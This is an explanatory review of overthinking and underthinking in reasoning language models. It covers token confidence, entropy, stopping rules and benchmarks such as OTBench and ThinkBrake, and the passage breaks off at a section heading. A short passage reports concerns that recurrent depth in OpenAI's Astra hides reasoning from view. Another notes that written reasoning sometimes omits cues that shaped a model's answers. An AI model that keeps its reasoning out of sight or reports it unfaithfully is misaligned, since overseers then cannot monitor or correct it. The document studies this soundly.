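# Overthinking and underthinking in reasoning models, and whether token confidence can guide their reasoning

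## How reasoning models think at length, and what token confidence measures

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long intermediate text, its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI popularised the design with o1 in September 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and published a recipe for training such models. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally. As a technical term, it means that the model writes text that works through a question step by step, and it does not imply that the model thinks as humans do.

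Chains of thought have brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but models often reason for too long or too little. Overthinking is reasoning that continues after the model could already give its best answer. Underthinking is too little reasoning along a line that would have succeeded. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, survey experiments in which accuracy rises with the length of the chain, peaks and then falls. They also report that models tend to write disproportionately long chains for simple problems and reason too little about complex ones. Shortening all chains uniformly would therefore help on some problems and hurt on others.

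A better rule would need some sign, while the model is still writing, of whether more writing will help. The probabilities that the model already computes for each next word are the candidate that requires the least extra computation. Many researchers have recently studied whether these probabilities can guide the decision to stop or continue.

### From tokens to a chain of thought

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabularies of current open models often have more than 100,000 entries. The model uses the sequence of integers to estimate the probability that each entry comes next. These probabilities, which sum to 1, are called the next-token distribution. In a programming example from Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort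 level in Claude Code* (2026), a well-trained model given the fragment "const x = await" puts a high probability on "fetch" and almost none on "banana". The software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a response of 200 tokens takes 200 passes.

The software usually picks each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1 again. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At T = 1 these stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at T = 2 roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. As T approaches 0, the software always takes the most probable token. When chance is involved, one model can write two quite different chains for the same question. A model's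 confidence figures also depend on whether a study reads the probabilities before or after the rescaling.

In a single pass, the model processes tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called its hidden state, which the next layer transforms. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba with about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), has 28 layers and hidden states of 1,536 numbers. The model computes the next-token distribution from the last layer's hidden state for the latest token. Hidden states can therefore contain information that is lost in the distribution, so some researchers prefer to examine them directly.

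A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the remedy to writing down one's working on a hard mathematics problem. The model writes an intermediate result, which becomes input for what follows. Open reasoning models typically put this working in a thinking section between two special markers, and the answer comes after the end marker. The end marker is a token with some probability at every point in the thinking, which stops when the software picks that token or the text reaches a length limit. An experimenter can also insert the end marker by hand to make the model answer early, with whatever it has worked out by then.

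Reasoning models learn to write long chains during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, using tools such as a symbolic mathematics system or a set of software tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, and training makes rewarded outputs more probable. As Raschka recounts, the rewards for DeepSeek-R1 depended on the final answer and the format of the response, not on the intermediate reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers had tried to use the intermediate reasoning too and found it did not help. Rewarding outcomes alone was enough for the model to start explaining its steps, backtracking and correcting itself.

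This kind of reward gives a correct answer the same score after 10,000 tokens as after 1,000, so it does not discourage redundant checks. Hu and colleagues describe two stages of training, in which outputs first shrink while the model acquires basic skills, then lengthen as it learns to connect those skills into plans.

### Highest probability, entropy and the geometric mean

Token confidence is a number computed from the next-token distribution that is high when one token dominates. The simplest version is the highest probability in the distribution. The other basic measure is entropy, which takes every token into account:

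H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy runs in the opposite direction from confidence. It is 0 when a single token has all the probability and reaches its maximum when all tokens are equally likely. A toy vocabulary of four tokens gives these values:

| Distribution | Highest probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Peaked: 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.24 bits |
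| Flat: 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 bits |

Many papers use the natural logarithm, which would turn the two entropies into 0.17 and 1.39 without changing anything of substance.

Entropy usually falls as the highest token probability rises, but it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 3.8 bits. A method that uses only the highest probability cannot distinguish a choice between two continuations from a choice among dozens. The token in the text is also not always the most likely one, because at temperatures above 0 the software sometimes draws a less likely token.

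A chain has thousands of tokens, so any practical method has to combine their values. Their product shrinks with length, which would make every long passage look doubtful. A hundred tokens at 0.95 each, for example, multiply to about 0.006. The geometric mean removes this effect by taking the n-th root of the product of n values. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and its cube root is about 0.71, close to the ordinary average of 0.73. A very low value reduces the geometric mean more than the ordinary average. With 0.05 in place of 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.33 and the ordinary average is 0.58. Some of the newer methods for steering reasoning depend on stepwise confidence, which is the geometric mean of the highest probabilities over one step of the chain (the text between two blank lines). Confidence variance measures how much stepwise confidence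 has fluctuated over the last few steps.

Averaging can also hide a token where the model is uncertain, because much of a chain consists of tokens that are almost certain, such as the second half of a long word or a number copied from the line above. Suppose a step has fifty tokens, and the model gives its top choice a probability of 0.99 at forty-nine of them and 0.3 at the other, where the reasoning could go in several directions. The geometric mean is about 0.97, only about 0.02 lower than if all fifty had a probability of 0.99.

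### What a high probability is about

A next-token probability measures only how likely a model is to produce a given token next. Methods that use it to control reasoning need it to also reflect whether the current line of reasoning is sound or whether the eventual answer will be correct. A token can have a high probability even when the reasoning is unsound or the answer is wrong.

A model that has finished a calculation may begin its next sentence with "So", "Thus", "Hence" or "Therefore", each with a probability of roughly a quarter. This distribution is as flat as the one in the table, but the choice affects only the wording. Uncertainty about the line of reasoning appears at other points, such as where the model could either continue with an algebraic substitution or switch to a proof by induction. Even there, a flat distribution is ambiguous because both routes may work, and a peaked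 one may mean only that the model has settled into a familiar pattern.

A model's certainty about its answer is harder to measure. Many different chains can lead to the same answer, so its overall probability is a sum over all of them, and there are too many to enumerate. Researchers estimate it by sampling several chains and counting how often each answer comes up. It takes less compute to interrupt one chain, prompt for a trial answer and look at the probabilities of its tokens. But those probabilities are conditioned on the text so far, including any errors. If a model has written that 17 × 24 is 398 (it is 408), it may copy 398 into the final answer with a probability close to 1. That probability reflects consistency with the earlier text, so a wrong chain can end in a very confident wrong answer.

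Models can also be confident when they fabricate. Anthropic describes a coding model that confidently calls an API that does not exist, and attributes this to weights that produce a plausible-looking sequence of tokens. Some studies surveyed by Hu and colleagues trace such fabrications to a mismatch between a model's uncertainty and its factual accuracy. Others found that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to abstain, even when a question has no answer. The survey also cites work in which reinforcement learning lowers the entropy of a model's outputs and makes its answers less varied. A peaked distribution in a reasoning model may therefore be partly a result of training, whether or not the problem is easy.

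Token confidence can still be useful. A stopping rule needs only that confidence tends to be higher when stopping is safe than when it is not, and experiments can test that. It does not need calibrated probabilities, where answers given at 0.8 are right 80 per cent of the time. The written reasoning poses a more awkward problem. The same survey reports that in controlled tasks, models sometimes reached correct answers after invalid or irrelevant reasoning, and in other experiments their written reasoning omitted cues that had demonstrably influenced the answer. In such cases, even a perfect measure of confidence in the written steps would not measure confidence in the process that produced the answer.

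### Effort settings and closed interfaces

In late 2026, users of commercial models control the length of reasoning by setting an effort level. OpenAI's developer documentation lists seven possible values, from "none" to "max", though each model accepts only some of them. Anthropic's *Effort* page lists five, from "low" to "max", and Google Cloud lists up to four for its Gemini 3 models. These settings work through training. Anthropic explains that the model receives the effort level alongside the prompt and has learned how to behave at each level, including how certain it should be before it treats a task as done. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A separate hard cap on tokens cuts off any response that reaches it.

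Anthropic writes that its team watches for overthinking during training because it makes models less effective. It advises users of its model Claude Fable 5.2 to start at the "high" level, which already provides most of the gain in capability, and warns that "max" costs more than the level below it, often for only a small improvement.

Outsiders can see very little of how these models arrive at a given length. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI bills customers for reasoning tokens but does not show them. Google's interface returns only the final output by default and a summary of the thinking on request, according to *Gemini thinking*. In the Google forum thread *Missing logprobs support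 in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer, J_Kvt, asked why token probabilities had disappeared, and a reply described the change as intended for the 3.x models.

The evidence for Anthropic covers only a compatibility layer for software written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for token probabilities and does not return the model's thinking. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents an interface that does return the chain of thought, although the temperature setting has no effect on it.

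Even full access to token probabilities would not reveal reasoning that never becomes text. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported that a technique behind Astra's improved performance would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. The technique is recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, explains that an ordinary model sends each token through its layers once, whereas a model with recurrent depth runs it through the same block of layers several times, feeding each round's output into the next. The intermediate rounds produce no words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other researchers at the company replied that they had limited their use of the technique so that the model's reasoning stays legible.

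Token confidence can be measured only for tokens the model writes. If a model did much of its exploring inside the loop, its text might show high confidence from the first line, because the uncertainty arose in rounds that produce no tokens. Every layered model does some computation that doesn't appear in its text, but recurrent depth increases the hidden share.

### Small open models and their tests

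Most experiments on token confidence use small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers who run such a model can record the full distribution at every token and read the hidden states at every layer. They can also intervene, for instance by inserting the end marker early or adding a chosen vector to the hidden states. Small models also need less computing power, which matters because one experiment may require thousands of long chains. Models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters run on one or a few graphics processors.

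Several of the most commonly tested models are "distilled" models. DeepSeek made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on reasoning chains written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and did not train them with reinforcement learning. Because they learned to reason at length by imitating R1, they may have picked up its habit of double-checking without its skill at judging when a check is worthwhile. Results on them may not hold for the large commercial models, and most outsiders can't test this because those models' interfaces are closed.

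Four benchmarks recur in these experiments. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic, and its test set has 1,319 problems. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from a larger collection of high-school competition mathematics. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a much harder contest with 30 problems a year, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and most studies use its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions.

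The usual score is Pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with a single sampled answer. On one year's AIME, each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points, and a model that solves half the problems has a standard error of about 9 points on one run. Careful studies therefore average over many runs. This reduces the noise from sampling, but not the uncertainty that comes from having so few problems.

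## Measuring overthinking, from 2+3 to OTBench

Overthinking wastes tokens, and it can lower accuracy if the model reaches a right answer and then abandons it. Experiments since late 2024 have consistently found that the waste is large. Estimates of the loss in accuracy differ widely, partly because some of them come from picking each chain's best stopping point after the fact.

### Thirteen solutions to one sum

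*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of overthinking. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, the reasoning models it tested used about twenty times as many tokens as conventional models to reach the same answer. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote 901 tokens and reached the answer thirteen times. It counted objects, checked the result by subtracting, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

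To measure this habit on ordinary test sets, the researchers had another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, divide each response into "solutions", meaning parts that explicitly state an answer. They examined responses from QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, GSM8K and ASDIV, a collection of elementary-school word problems. Most responses contained two to four solutions. In more than 92 per cent of the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. The models produced more solutions for easier problems. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 on the two lowest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 3.9 on the two highest, although the harder problems took more tokens overall.

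Their first measure, outcome efficiency, is the share of a response that the model needed to reach its first correct answer:

outcome efficiency = (1/N) Σ σᵢ · T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ

Here N is the number of problems, Tᵢ is the length of response i in tokens, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer. The factor σᵢ is 1 if any solution in the response is correct and 0 otherwise. In the 2+3 example, the first solution took 39 tokens, so the efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3 per cent. On MATH-500, efficiency was 52.3 per cent for QwQ-32B-Preview and 51.0 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. On the much easier ASDIV, it was lower, at 41.9 and 45.9 per cent.

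Because extra solutions could be useful second looks at a problem, Chen and colleagues also measured process efficiency, the share of tokens in solutions that introduce a new strategy, whether or not their answers are right. GPT-4o sorted the thirteen solutions to 2+3 into seven strategies. The first solutions to use each strategy total 323 tokens, for a process efficiency of 35.8 per cent. On the three test sets, the two reasoning models scored between 62 and 71 per cent. The second solution often repeated the first one's method as a double-check, while the third was more likely to try a new one.

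Both measures cover only waste. A response that reaches the right answer and then abandons it still has σᵢ = 1, so outcome efficiency does not capture the lost accuracy. Outcome efficiency also falls when a model fails more problems. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gives one solution per problem, so its score of 75.4 per cent on MATH-500 is the same as its accuracy.

Low efficiency also doesn't prove that the later solutions are useless. When Chen and colleagues retrained QwQ-32B-Preview to prefer responses that end at the first correct solution, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 93.0 to 91.0 per cent, a difference of ten problems. Retraining it to prefer responses that keep one more correct solution as a check gave 92.8 per cent and still cut the average length from 2,408 tokens to 1,331.

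### Where the correct answer first appears

Another way to measure overthinking is to count the tokens a model generates after it has reached its final answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that these make up 41 to 52 per cent of reasoning tokens across five models and five benchmarks. The count includes cases where the final answer is wrong.

In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) present a method that makes hesitation words less probable when the model's hidden states suggest that little work remains. They also measured how early the correct answer appears, using a language model to mark the first step of each reasoning chain that contained it. The median position was 32.7% of the way through the steps for QwQ-32B and 42.7% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in between. In half of QwQ-32B's chains, about two thirds or more of the steps came after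 the correct answer. The position varied widely from problem to problem.

These figures probably overstate the avoidable waste. A judge looking for the correct answer can spot it as soon as it appears, even if it is one of several candidates and the model has no reason yet to prefer it. Tu and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a small neural network to tell from the hidden states whether a chain had passed the point. The network classified 92 to 95 per cent of steps correctly, depending on the model, but they found that it mostly reacted to phrases such as "Final answer" and "In conclusion". If the first conclusion was wrong and the model would have gone on to correct it, the network stopped the chain too soon. On MATH-500 it cut Qwen3-4B's average from 6,749 tokens to 5,450, and accuracy fell from 96.2 to 95.2 per cent.

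### OTBench: one chain, many stopping points

In October 2026, Guan, Li and colleagues directly tested what a model would answer if someone stopped its reasoning, which reading the chain for answers does not show. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* reports these measurements and turns them into a benchmark called OTBench.

They had a model write a full chain and divided it at its blank lines, merging short neighbouring blocks until the steps averaged about 256 tokens. At each boundary they cut the chain, inserted the end marker and sampled 16 trial answers. They did the same with no thinking and with the complete chain. The share of correct answers at each point gives a curve of accuracy against tokens for that chain. Because the text before each cut stays the same, the curve shows how each further stretch of reasoning changed the accuracy,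 apart from sampling noise.

The peak of the curve is the earliest point with the highest measured accuracy. Guan and colleagues define two quantities from it:

overthinking ratio = 1 − (tokens at the peak / tokens in the full chain)

accuracy degradation = accuracy at the peak − accuracy at the end

Suppose a chain of 8,000 tokens reaches its highest accuracy, 0.9, after 3,000 tokens and ends at 0.8. The overthinking ratio is 1 − 3,000/8,000, or 62.5 per cent, and the accuracy degradation is 10 percentage points. If the accuracy had stayed at 0.9 to the end, the ratio would be the same and the degradation would be zero.

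The six models are GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, two Qwen3 thinking models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Each wrote 16 chains for each of 963 questions, which makes 92,448 chains and about 577 million tokens of thinking. The questions come from three years of AIME, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The averages over the six models are:

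| Benchmark group | Thinking tokens per chain | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13,121 | 57.2% | 4.88 points |
| MATH-500 | 3,678 | 78.8% | 1.83 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 5,668 | 61.4% | 16.98 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 10,659 | 59.9% | 12.42 points |
| Mean | 8,281 | 64.3% | 9.03 points |

On MATH-500 the models spent almost four fifths of their tokens after the peak but lost less than 2 points of accuracy, while on GPQA they spent a smaller share and lost 17 points. Much of the difference in waste comes from how easy MATH-500 is for these models. Without thinking, they already answered 69 per cent of its questions correctly, against 37 per cent on GPQA, so many chains had little left to gain. Across the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, the correlation between the share of tokens spent after the peak and the accuracy lost was −0.33. Tests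 on MATH-500 alone can therefore show that a method saves many tokens, but they show almost nothing about lost accuracy.

The models' overthinking ratios ranged from 41.1 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B, which also had the smallest loss, 5.64 points. Among the distilled models, the loss shrank with size, from 13.40 points at 7 billion parameters to 8.88 at 32 billion.

Even two chains by the same model for the same question differed on average by 20 percentage points in overthinking ratio and 10 points in degradation. If those differences are real, no token limit set in advance for a question can suit all its chains. But some of the variation comes from how OTBench finds the peak.

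### How much of the loss is noise

Sixteen answers give only a rough estimate of accuracy, and the highest of many rough estimates is likely to be too high by chance. If a chain had 20 stopping points and the true chance of a correct answer were one half at each, stopping early would neither help nor hurt. But with 16 answers per point, the highest of the 20 estimates would average about 0.73, so the formula would give a loss of about 23 percentage points where none exists. It would also give an overthinking ratio somewhat above 50 per cent, because the highest estimate could fall anywhere in the chain and ties go to the earliest point.

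This error is small when a model is nearly always right, since accuracy cannot exceed 1, and large when its answers are mixed. Noise alone would therefore produce some of the contrast between MATH-500 and GPQA.

In an appendix, Guan and colleagues recalculated both measures with fewer of their recorded answers:

| Answers per stopping point | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation |
|---|---|---|
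| 4 | 74.7% | 11.07 points |
| 8 | 69.1% | 9.87 points |
| 12 | 66.2% | 9.34 points |
| 16 | 64.3% | 9.03 points |

Both measures are still falling at 16 answers, and the researchers caution that this may be too few to find the true peak. Sampling noise shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers. The four losses lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against that quantity, and the line reaches about 7 points for an unlimited number of answers. This crude extrapolation suggests a noise-free loss of between 7 and 9 points. The ratio does not follow a straight line and falls faster towards the end, so its noise-free value could be well below 64 per cent.

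The published 95 per cent interval for the loss, 8.36 to 9.72 points, does not account for this error, because the calculation resamples questions and chains but keeps the trial answers fixed. A common remedy is to pick the peak with half of the answers and measure its accuracy with the other half. The appendices do not include such a correction.

The overthinking ratio also counts a chain as 100 per cent overthinking if none of its trial answers is correct. The chain's curve is then flat at zero, so its earliest maximum is at the start. Yet such a chain is a failed attempt at a hard problem, and the model never had a right answer to stop at.

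Even with perfect measurements, accuracy degradation would overstate how much accuracy early stopping could recover, because it compares each chain's final accuracy with its best point, which is known only in hindsight. Suppose that after 3,000 tokens each chain's trial answers are right half the time, and that the next 1,000 tokens raise accuracy to 100% in half of the chains and lower it to 0% in the rest. By the formula, the chains that improved lost nothing and the others lost 50 points, so the mean degradation is 25 points. Yet stopping every chain at 3,000 tokens would leave average accuracy unchanged at 50%.

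### Correct answers that do not last

In *Thinking Past the Answer* (June 2026), Caldarella, Talon and colleagues distinguished verbose from harmful overthinking. Overthinking is verbose if the model reaches a correct answer and keeps it to the end, and harmful if it reaches a correct answer but finishes with a wrong one. They studied five models that reason about images, on six benchmarks of diagrams, charts and visual mathematics. At each line break in a chain of reasoning, they cut the chain, added a sentence announcing that the model had suddenly got the answer, and took one trial answer.

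The harm rate is the share of questions where some trial answer was right and the final one was wrong. It therefore equals the gap between a model's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have if it stopped at its first correct answer. For VL-Rethinker on the diagram benchmark AI2D, stopping there would raise accuracy from 83.6 to 90.7 per cent. The gaps were larger for two text-only models. Qwen3's accuracy would rise from 55.8 to 77.9 per cent on GPQA and from 58.3 to 91.7 per cent on AIME 2025.

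Luck matters more here than in OTBench, because a single correct answer at any point is enough. Qwen3's chains on GPQA averaged 125 steps, and even ten independent guesses among four options include the right one 94 per cent of the time. A model that wavered between options would therefore often appear to have had the answer and lost it. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harm was more common on free-form questions (0.24) than on multiple-choice ones (0.11), the opposite of what guessing would produce. This is a fair argument against blind guessing as the main cause, but it does not rule out that a model briefly considers the right answer as one of several candidates and gives it because the experimenter interrupts at that moment.

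Their test of early stopping is informative whatever the true harm rate is. They stopped each chain once the trial answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. Without this rule, the chains averaged 17.2 steps and 66.5 per cent accuracy. Stopping after five unchanged answers reduced the average length to 8.9 steps and accuracy to 64.3 per cent, and raised the harm rate from 10.1 to 18.4 per cent. A shorter chain wastes fewer steps but gives the model fewer chances to recover from a mistake.

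In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), Zhou, Rong and Lin tested the loss without choosing points in hindsight. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B problems from MATH-500 and asked for a trial answer every 512 tokens. In each chain they took the first correct trial answer within 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the chain ended. They then had the model continue four separate times from each of these 379 points. The continuations ended with the right answer 3.6 percentage points less often than stopping at those points would have (95 per cent interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer.

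The losses were concentrated in a few problems. Twelve of the points came from chains that had ended wrong, and new continuations from those points kept the correct answer only 47.9 per cent of the time, against 98.0 per cent from the other points. Because every point starts from a correct answer, the test can measure only losses. Continuing can only help when the current answer is wrong, and a stopping rule without access to the solutions has to handle both cases.

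A model can also give a wrong trial answer and still finish with the right one. At 90 of the points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence into the chain claiming that there had been an error and that a wrong answer was correct. Trial answers taken immediately afterwards were right only 32.2 per cent of the time. When the model went on reasoning, it finished with the right answer 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 94.4 per cent without the false hint.

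The same researchers suggest that some graphs show accuracy falling as the token budget grows because they often average over only the chains still running at each budget. Suppose three of four chains have the right answer, and two of those three finish early. Accuracy among the remaining chains drops from 75 to 50 per cent although no answer has changed. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Chains that kept running improved by 8.5 points, but the departure of successful chains lowered the average by 16.8. The same two effects appeared in all ten other configurations, which covered six models in total.

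This effect may also explain a curve published by Caldarella and colleagues, in which the probability of still being correct falls to about 0.2 some 100 steps after the first correct answer. Their chains averaged about 17 steps, so the few that run for another 100 are likely to be the ones going wrong.

OTBench follows fixed chains to their end, so its two measures do not have this problem. On MATH-500, it found a loss of 2.82 points for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, close to the 2.5 points that Zhou and colleagues found with hindsight for the same model on the harder part of that benchmark. The evidence for a small loss on competition mathematics is therefore fairly consistent. There has been no comparable test of the much larger losses on GPQA and LiveCodeBench, which account for most of OTBench's 9-point average.

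### Ideal limits and published methods

Guan and colleagues also used their curves to calculate the highest accuracy that three kinds of stopping rule could reach at each average number of tokens, if every choice were made with full knowledge of the curves. Routing decides, before the model starts, whether a question gets full thinking or none. A fixed budget sets a token limit for each question and applies it to all its chains. Early exit chooses a separate stopping point for every chain. Full thinking gives 72.33 per cent accuracy.

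| Strategy | Share of tokens needed to match full thinking | Highest accuracy | Share of tokens needed for the highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 71.4% | about 73% | 94.2% |
| Fixed budget | 35.0% | about 76% | 87.2% |
| Early exit | 14.2% | about 81% | 58.6% |

The order of the strategies follows from their definitions. Full thinking and no thinking are possible token limits, and a shared limit is one possible set of separate stopping points, so each more flexible strategy can do at least as well as the one above it. The sizes of the gaps are less certain. Early exit picks each chain's best stopping point from 16 answers, while a routing decision or a shared limit pools 256 answers from 16 chains, so lucky estimates inflate the maximum for early exit the most. That maximum of 81 per cent, which is the accuracy of full thinking plus the 9-point degradation, includes this inflation.

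The ideal chooser also saves tokens in a way no real rule could fully match. When a chain never produces a correct answer, the chooser cuts all of its thinking without lowering accuracy. To save as much, a real rule would have to detect at the first token that the chain will never produce a correct answer.

Guan and colleagues compared one published method of each kind with its limit. ThinkSwitcher estimates from the question how much thinking would help, Predictive Scheduling estimates a token budget, and ThinkBrake decides while the model is writing. All three fell short of their limits. The researchers plot the gaps but don't give numbers for them.

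The original paper, *ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025), does allow a numerical comparison. At the end of each sentence, its rule compares the probabilities of the end marker and the most probable other token as the next token. It stops the chain when the logarithm of the other token's probability divided by the end marker's is no more than a set threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.1, the chain stops as soon as the other token is at most about 1.1 times as probable as the end marker.

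With hindsight, stopping each of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's reasoning chains at its best sentence would raise accuracy to about 94 per cent on GSM8K, MATH-500 and two years of AIME, and would save 54 per cent of the thinking tokens. The actual rule lowered the model's average on those four benchmarks from 85.9 to 80.4 per cent. Most of the drop came from AIME 2025, where accuracy fell from 76.2 to 62.8 per cent. On MATH-500, accuracy rose slightly, from 95.3 to 96.6 per cent.

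Song and colleagues had better results with larger models, but removed a smaller share of the tokens. On average across six mathematics and science benchmarks, ThinkBrake removed 8.2 per cent of Qwen3-32B's thinking tokens and left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 82.6 per cent compared with 82.4 without it. On tests of tool use, where the model has to call the right functions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking improved from 84.3 to 86.6 per cent with 22.6 per cent fewer tokens.

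Stopping rules can gain little accuracy on MATH-500. Zhou and colleagues found that using the solutions to choose each chain's best checkpoint would raise accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for the 7-billion one, while saving 39 per cent of the tokens. They then replayed 44 configurations of practical stopping rules on the smaller model's chains. Every configuration that saved tokens lowered accuracy, by between 0.9 and 45.5 points.

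## Measuring underthinking, and the two meanings of the word

A rule that ends reasoning chains early can cut off a model just before it finds the right answer. Judging that risk requires a measure of underthinking, but researchers use the word for two different faults. In January 2025 it meant abandoning a promising line of reasoning too soon, often within a very long chain. Other researchers have since used it for reasoning that is too short for the problem.

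### Promising lines that models abandon

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the first meaning in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. Several of them had also worked on the 2+3 study. In their main example, QwQ-32B-Preview is given a problem with two equations that describe ellipses. It starts with a workable approach, setting the two expressions equal, but drops it after 411 tokens. It then tries 24 other approaches and ends with a guess after 7,681 tokens.

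To find such cases systematically, the researchers divided each chain into "thoughts", stretches of reasoning that follow one approach. They read QwQ's responses and collected expressions that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively". Llama-3.3-70B then searched each response for these expressions and classified each one as a real change or only a habit of style. On MATH-500, the number of thoughts rose with problem difficulty.

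A model that switches thoughts frequently may never have had a workable idea, so switching alone does not show that it gave up on a good one. Wang and colleagues therefore had two distilled DeepSeek models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, judge every thought. Each judge was given the problem, the thought and the correct answer, and rated out of 2 its confidence that the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if at least one judge gave it a 2. By this test, more than 70 per cent of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought.

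The judges' error rate makes the 70 per cent figure hard to interpret. In a check on 90 AIME problems, they correctly classified 82.9 per cent of correct thoughts and 81.8 per cent of incorrect ones, so they marked about 18 per cent of incorrect thoughts as correct. If these errors were independent, a response with ten incorrect thoughts would have an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one marked as correct. Errors probably cluster on particular problems, which would lower that chance, but they could still account for much of the 70 per cent.

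The judges also knew the answer, and the 32-billion-parameter judge is much better at AIME problems than QwQ-32B-Preview, so it might complete a line of reasoning that QwQ could not. A more direct test would have the original model continue from the abandoned thought, much as Zhou and colleagues later did from correct trial answers.

Wang and colleagues turned these judgements into a score:

underthinking score = (1/N) Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ)

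Here N is the number of wrong responses, Tᵢ is the length of response i in tokens, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. The ellipse example scores 1 − 411/7,681, or 94.6 per cent. A response with no correct thought scores 0. The formula resembles the outcome efficiency of Chen and colleagues, but it applies to wrong responses and measures the share of tokens after the useful part.

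| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Underthinking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, level 5 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 84.3% | 58.2% |
| MATH-500, level 5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5% | 65.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | QwQ-32B-Preview | 59.6% | 48.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 58.8% |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 46.7% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3% | 37.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 is more accurate on all three test sets but has the higher underthinking score on two of them. A low score is not necessarily good, because a model that never finds a workable approach scores 0. Mistakenly marking one early approach as workable can also push a response's score close to 100 per cent.

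### The figures of 225 and 418 per cent

The paper's most quoted finding is that reasoning models use 225 per cent more tokens in wrong answers than in correct ones, "due to 418% more frequent thought-switching behaviors". Both numbers come from its introduction, which refers to a graph of results on AIME 2024 alone, but *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats them as results from several benchmarks.

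An increase of 225 per cent means 3.25 times as many tokens, and 418 per cent means 5.18 times as many switches, so the number of switches per token is only about 1.6 times as high. Most of the extra switching accompanies the extra length. The sample is also small, since the reported accuracies correspond to only 16 wrong answers for QwQ-32B-Preview and 8 for DeepSeek-R1.

Wrong answers are still longer in newer models. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) compared correct and wrong runs for seven models on 113 mathematics problems. Wrong runs were longer for every model, from 1.3 times as long for GPT-5.4 Pro to 3.4 times for GLM 5.1. But most of the correct answers were to ten problems that humans had already solved, while nearly all the other problems were open research problems. The comparison is therefore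 largely between easier and harder problems, and the causal wording ("due to") in the 2025 paper has the same weakness.

### A penalty on switching words

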